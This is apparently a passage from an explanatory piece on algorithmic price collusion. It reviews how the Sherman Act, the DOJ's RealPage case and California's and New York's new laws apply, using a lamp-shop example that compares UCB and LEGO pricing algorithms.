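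The case for narrower bans is mainly practical. To check whether two landlords send their data to the same company, a regulator doesn't need to estimate demand, costs or regret, or wait years for a result. Shared software is also one of the most likely reasons for sellers' price trials to move together. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite work by Calder-Wang and Kim that links common rental-pricing software, including RealPage's, to higher US rents during economic recoveries. Hartline and colleagues themselves favour closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information. They also favour legal protection for algorithms that pass a statistical test.

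### What US law covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. Harrington argues that pricing programs don't violate it when they collude without human intervention.

In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents.

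California's law applies to all industries. The governor approved the California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) on October 6, 2025, and it took effect the following January. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends. *Algorithmic Accountability*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, quotes the law's definition of a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to influence prices. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint only has to make an agreement plausible and needn't rule out that the firms acted independently.

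New York's law, in force since December 15, 2025, covers only residential rents. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) describes it as a ban on landlords setting rents with AI-driven programs. The New York State Senate's official summary (2025) describes a narrower ban on knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement between landlords not to compete, including through software that performs a "coordinating function" for them. The law doesn't seem to cover a landlord whose own program learns only from that landlord's vacancies. Hartline and colleagues overstate both state laws by citing them as examples of complete bans on algorithms.

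None of these rules applies to two lamp shops that independently run UCB on their own profits and end up at 0.80, because the shops have no agreement, no shared program and no data about each other.

Even if both shops bought UCB from the same supplier, California's definition would not apply as long as each copy used only its own shop's data. An earlier draft might have covered them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the April 2025 version defined a common pricing algorithm as one that processed "the same or substantially similar data" to set prices, with no mention of competitors.

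The final definition would fit a shared copy of LEGO better, because LEGO uses rivals' prices and the definition doesn't exempt public data. Using LEGO would be illegal only as part of an agreement or if someone coerced a shop into adopting its prices. But in the lamp market, LEGO leads to the competitive price of 0.40, while the shared UCB program, which falls outside the definition, can lead to 0.80.
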